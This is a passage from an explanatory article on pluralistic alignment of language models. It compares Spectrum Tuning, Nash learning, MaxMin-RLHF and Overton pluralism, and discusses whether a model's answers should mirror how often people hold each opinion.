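The researchers trained three base models this way and tested them on seven datasets from outside the training data. On international survey questions, the divergence between Gemma 3 12B's answers and people's was 0.094 for the base model, 0.270 for the standard tuned version and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning. Across the 21 combinations of model and dataset, Spectrum Tuning did better than the base model in 10, tied in 10 and did worse in 1. The standard tuned versions did worse than the base models in 20.

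These numbers understate how well Spectrum Tuning compares with the base models, because the divergence considers only the valid options. The base models put about half of their probability on text that wasn't a valid option. Spectrum Tuning raised the share on valid options above 90%, close to that of the standard tuned models.

The method has drawbacks as a replacement for ordinary tuning. The resulting models were about as capable as the base models on general tests and generally worse than the standard tuned versions. On chat prompts, they often ignored requirements such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that giving the best single answer and covering a whole distribution fundamentally conflict, so developers may need a separate model for each. The method also needs samples of real answers, and nobody has polled the public on most of the questions people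 ask chatbots.

### What an average hides

A preference game starts from different data. Its preference model averages everyone's preferences, so it doesn't show who agrees with whom. For example, two cities could disagree about cars in different ways, and the averages wouldn't show who agrees with whom in either city.

| Ranking, from best to worst | Compromise city | Divided city |
|---|---|---|
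| Ban, charge, no ban | 40% | 5% |
| Ban, no ban, charge | 0% | 20% |
| Charge, ban, no ban | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| Charge, no ban, ban | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| No ban, ban, charge | 0% | 15% |
| No ban, charge, ban | 35% | 0% |

In both cities, people prefer the charge to the ban by 60 to 40 and to having no ban by 65 to 35, and they prefer the ban to having no ban by 52.5 to 47.5. A perfect preference model would therefore give the same outputs for both cities, and training would produce the same policy, which always argues for the charge. But in the compromise city (the earlier example), a quarter of people rank the charge first and nobody ranks it last, while in the divided city, 60% rank it first and 35% rank it last. The equilibrium is the same whether the charge is a broad compromise or the choice of a majority that overrides a large minority.

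More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can reproduce the shares of first choices from averaged pairwise preferences, because different populations can have the same averages. The averages do limit the possible shares, and in this example anywhere from 25% to 60% of people could rank the charge first. The paper's method works out which shares are possible and builds a policy that guarantees each answer at least some fraction of its true share. An adjustable setting moves the policy between proportionality and always choosing the majority winner. But this proportionality counts only first choices, so in the compromise city the charge gets no credit for being the second choice of the 75% who don't rank it first.

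The distortion guarantee mentioned earlier is a reasonable defence of averaging, because it limits how far Nash learning can fall short of the best achievable average satisfaction. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that without a KL constraint, the worst case for RLHF and DPO is at least about twice as bad as for Nash learning. With a KL constraint, the worst case for RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially as people's choices become more decisive, or have no limit at all, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same. Nash learning is therefore the safer choice if the aim is average satisfaction, but the average can be high even when a minority never gets an answer it likes.

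### Keeping groups separate

The alternative is to record who made each comparison and model the groups separately. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best explains that rater's choices. They then refit each reward model to its own raters, and repeat until the groups settle. Training maximizes the score of whichever group $u$ is currently worst off:

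$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_u(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$$

In a test on Tulu 2 7B with two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4, a single reward model trained on equal numbers of raters from each group predicted both groups' choices about equally well (67% and 70% accuracy). When one group had ten times as many raters, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

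The trained models showed the same problem. With a 10 to 1 majority, the model trained on a single reward won only 45% to 46% of comparisons with the original model when GPT-4 judged by the minority's taste. MaxMin-RLHF won 56% to 60%, and it also did slightly better than the single-reward model by the majority's taste. The test used only 50 prompts, so small differences mean little, but MaxMin-RLHF raised the win rate by the minority's taste by at least 10 percentage points in all three datasets.

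One answer can often satisfy two stylistic preferences. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a review can be both. It is harder for one answer to satisfy both supporters and opponents of a car ban. Suppose each group scores its own side's case at 1 and the other side's at 0. Ignoring the KL penalty, the policy that maximizes the worse-off group's average score argues each side half the time, even if one group is 99% of the population. If both groups score a balanced essay at 0.6, the best policy is to give the essay every time, since 0.6 is higher than the 0.5 each group averages when the policy alternates. Protecting the worst-off group can therefore overrepresent a tiny minority or remove all variety across samples, depending on which answers are available.

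Grouping raters also creates practical problems. Developers need enough comparisons from each rater to place that rater in a group, and they have to train and store a reward model for each group. Chakraborty and colleagues fixed the number of groups at two, which matched how they had built the data, but in real populations the number isn't known. The scores also have to be comparable across groups, because a group whose reward model happens to give low scores will look worst off and dominate training. Cai and colleagues note that methods of this type depend strongly on the chosen welfare function, the rule for combining the groups' interests. Someone has to choose that rule, because it can't be determined from the comparisons.

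A developer can also train a model to cover several views in each answer, which avoids dividing probability among different answers. Modular Pluralism, a 2024 method, combined a general model with several models of particular communities and used another model to summarize their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to write such answers directly.

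### Should frequency decide?

Supporters of preserving minority views argue that disagreement is informative. The roadmap objects that standard preference training treats differences between people as noise around an average opinion. It also argues that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and that many societies value pluralism for its own sake. If a model expresses each opinion as often as people hold it, developers also don't have to decide which opinions to preserve.

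One objection is that some common opinions are false or harmful. If a fifth of people believe that a safe vaccine causes a disease, a distributionally pluralistic model will assert this to a fifth of the people who ask. The roadmap acknowledges the problem, and Santurkar and colleagues warn against treating their own scores as a target, because a model that matched some groups perfectly would repeat racist views. A steerable model that adapts to each user's politics may also reinforce them. The choice of population is contentious too, since it isn't obvious whose opinions a chatbot with users in 100 countries should represent.

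Overton pluralism doesn't avoid the difficulty. Under the roadmap's definition, a position can count as reasonable if some evidence supports it or if large parts of the population agree with it, so a popular falsehood might qualify. Presenting that falsehood as equal to the truth would be false balance. The roadmap suggests stating how much support or certainty each position has, but says language models have trouble doing this. It also allows developers to decide which answers are unreasonable and exclude them. That gives developers considerable power over public debate, and views that most people once thought unreasonable have sometimes turned out to be right.

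Separating questions of fact from questions of value makes much of this dispute easier. How much a car ban would reduce air pollution is a factual question, and the share of people who believe each estimate is a poor guide to the answer. Whether cleaner air is worth longer journeys for disabled residents is partly a question of value, and there the spread of opinion matters much more. Even then, giving each view as often as people hold it suits simulating a survey better than giving advice, because someone who asks once and gets the case against a ban can't know that the next person will get the case for it.

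If 60% of people hold a false belief and prefer answers that agree with it, a proportional model repeats the falsehood 60% of the time, while the unpenalized Nash policy repeats it every time. The objection about false beliefs is therefore not a reason to prefer the Nash policy.
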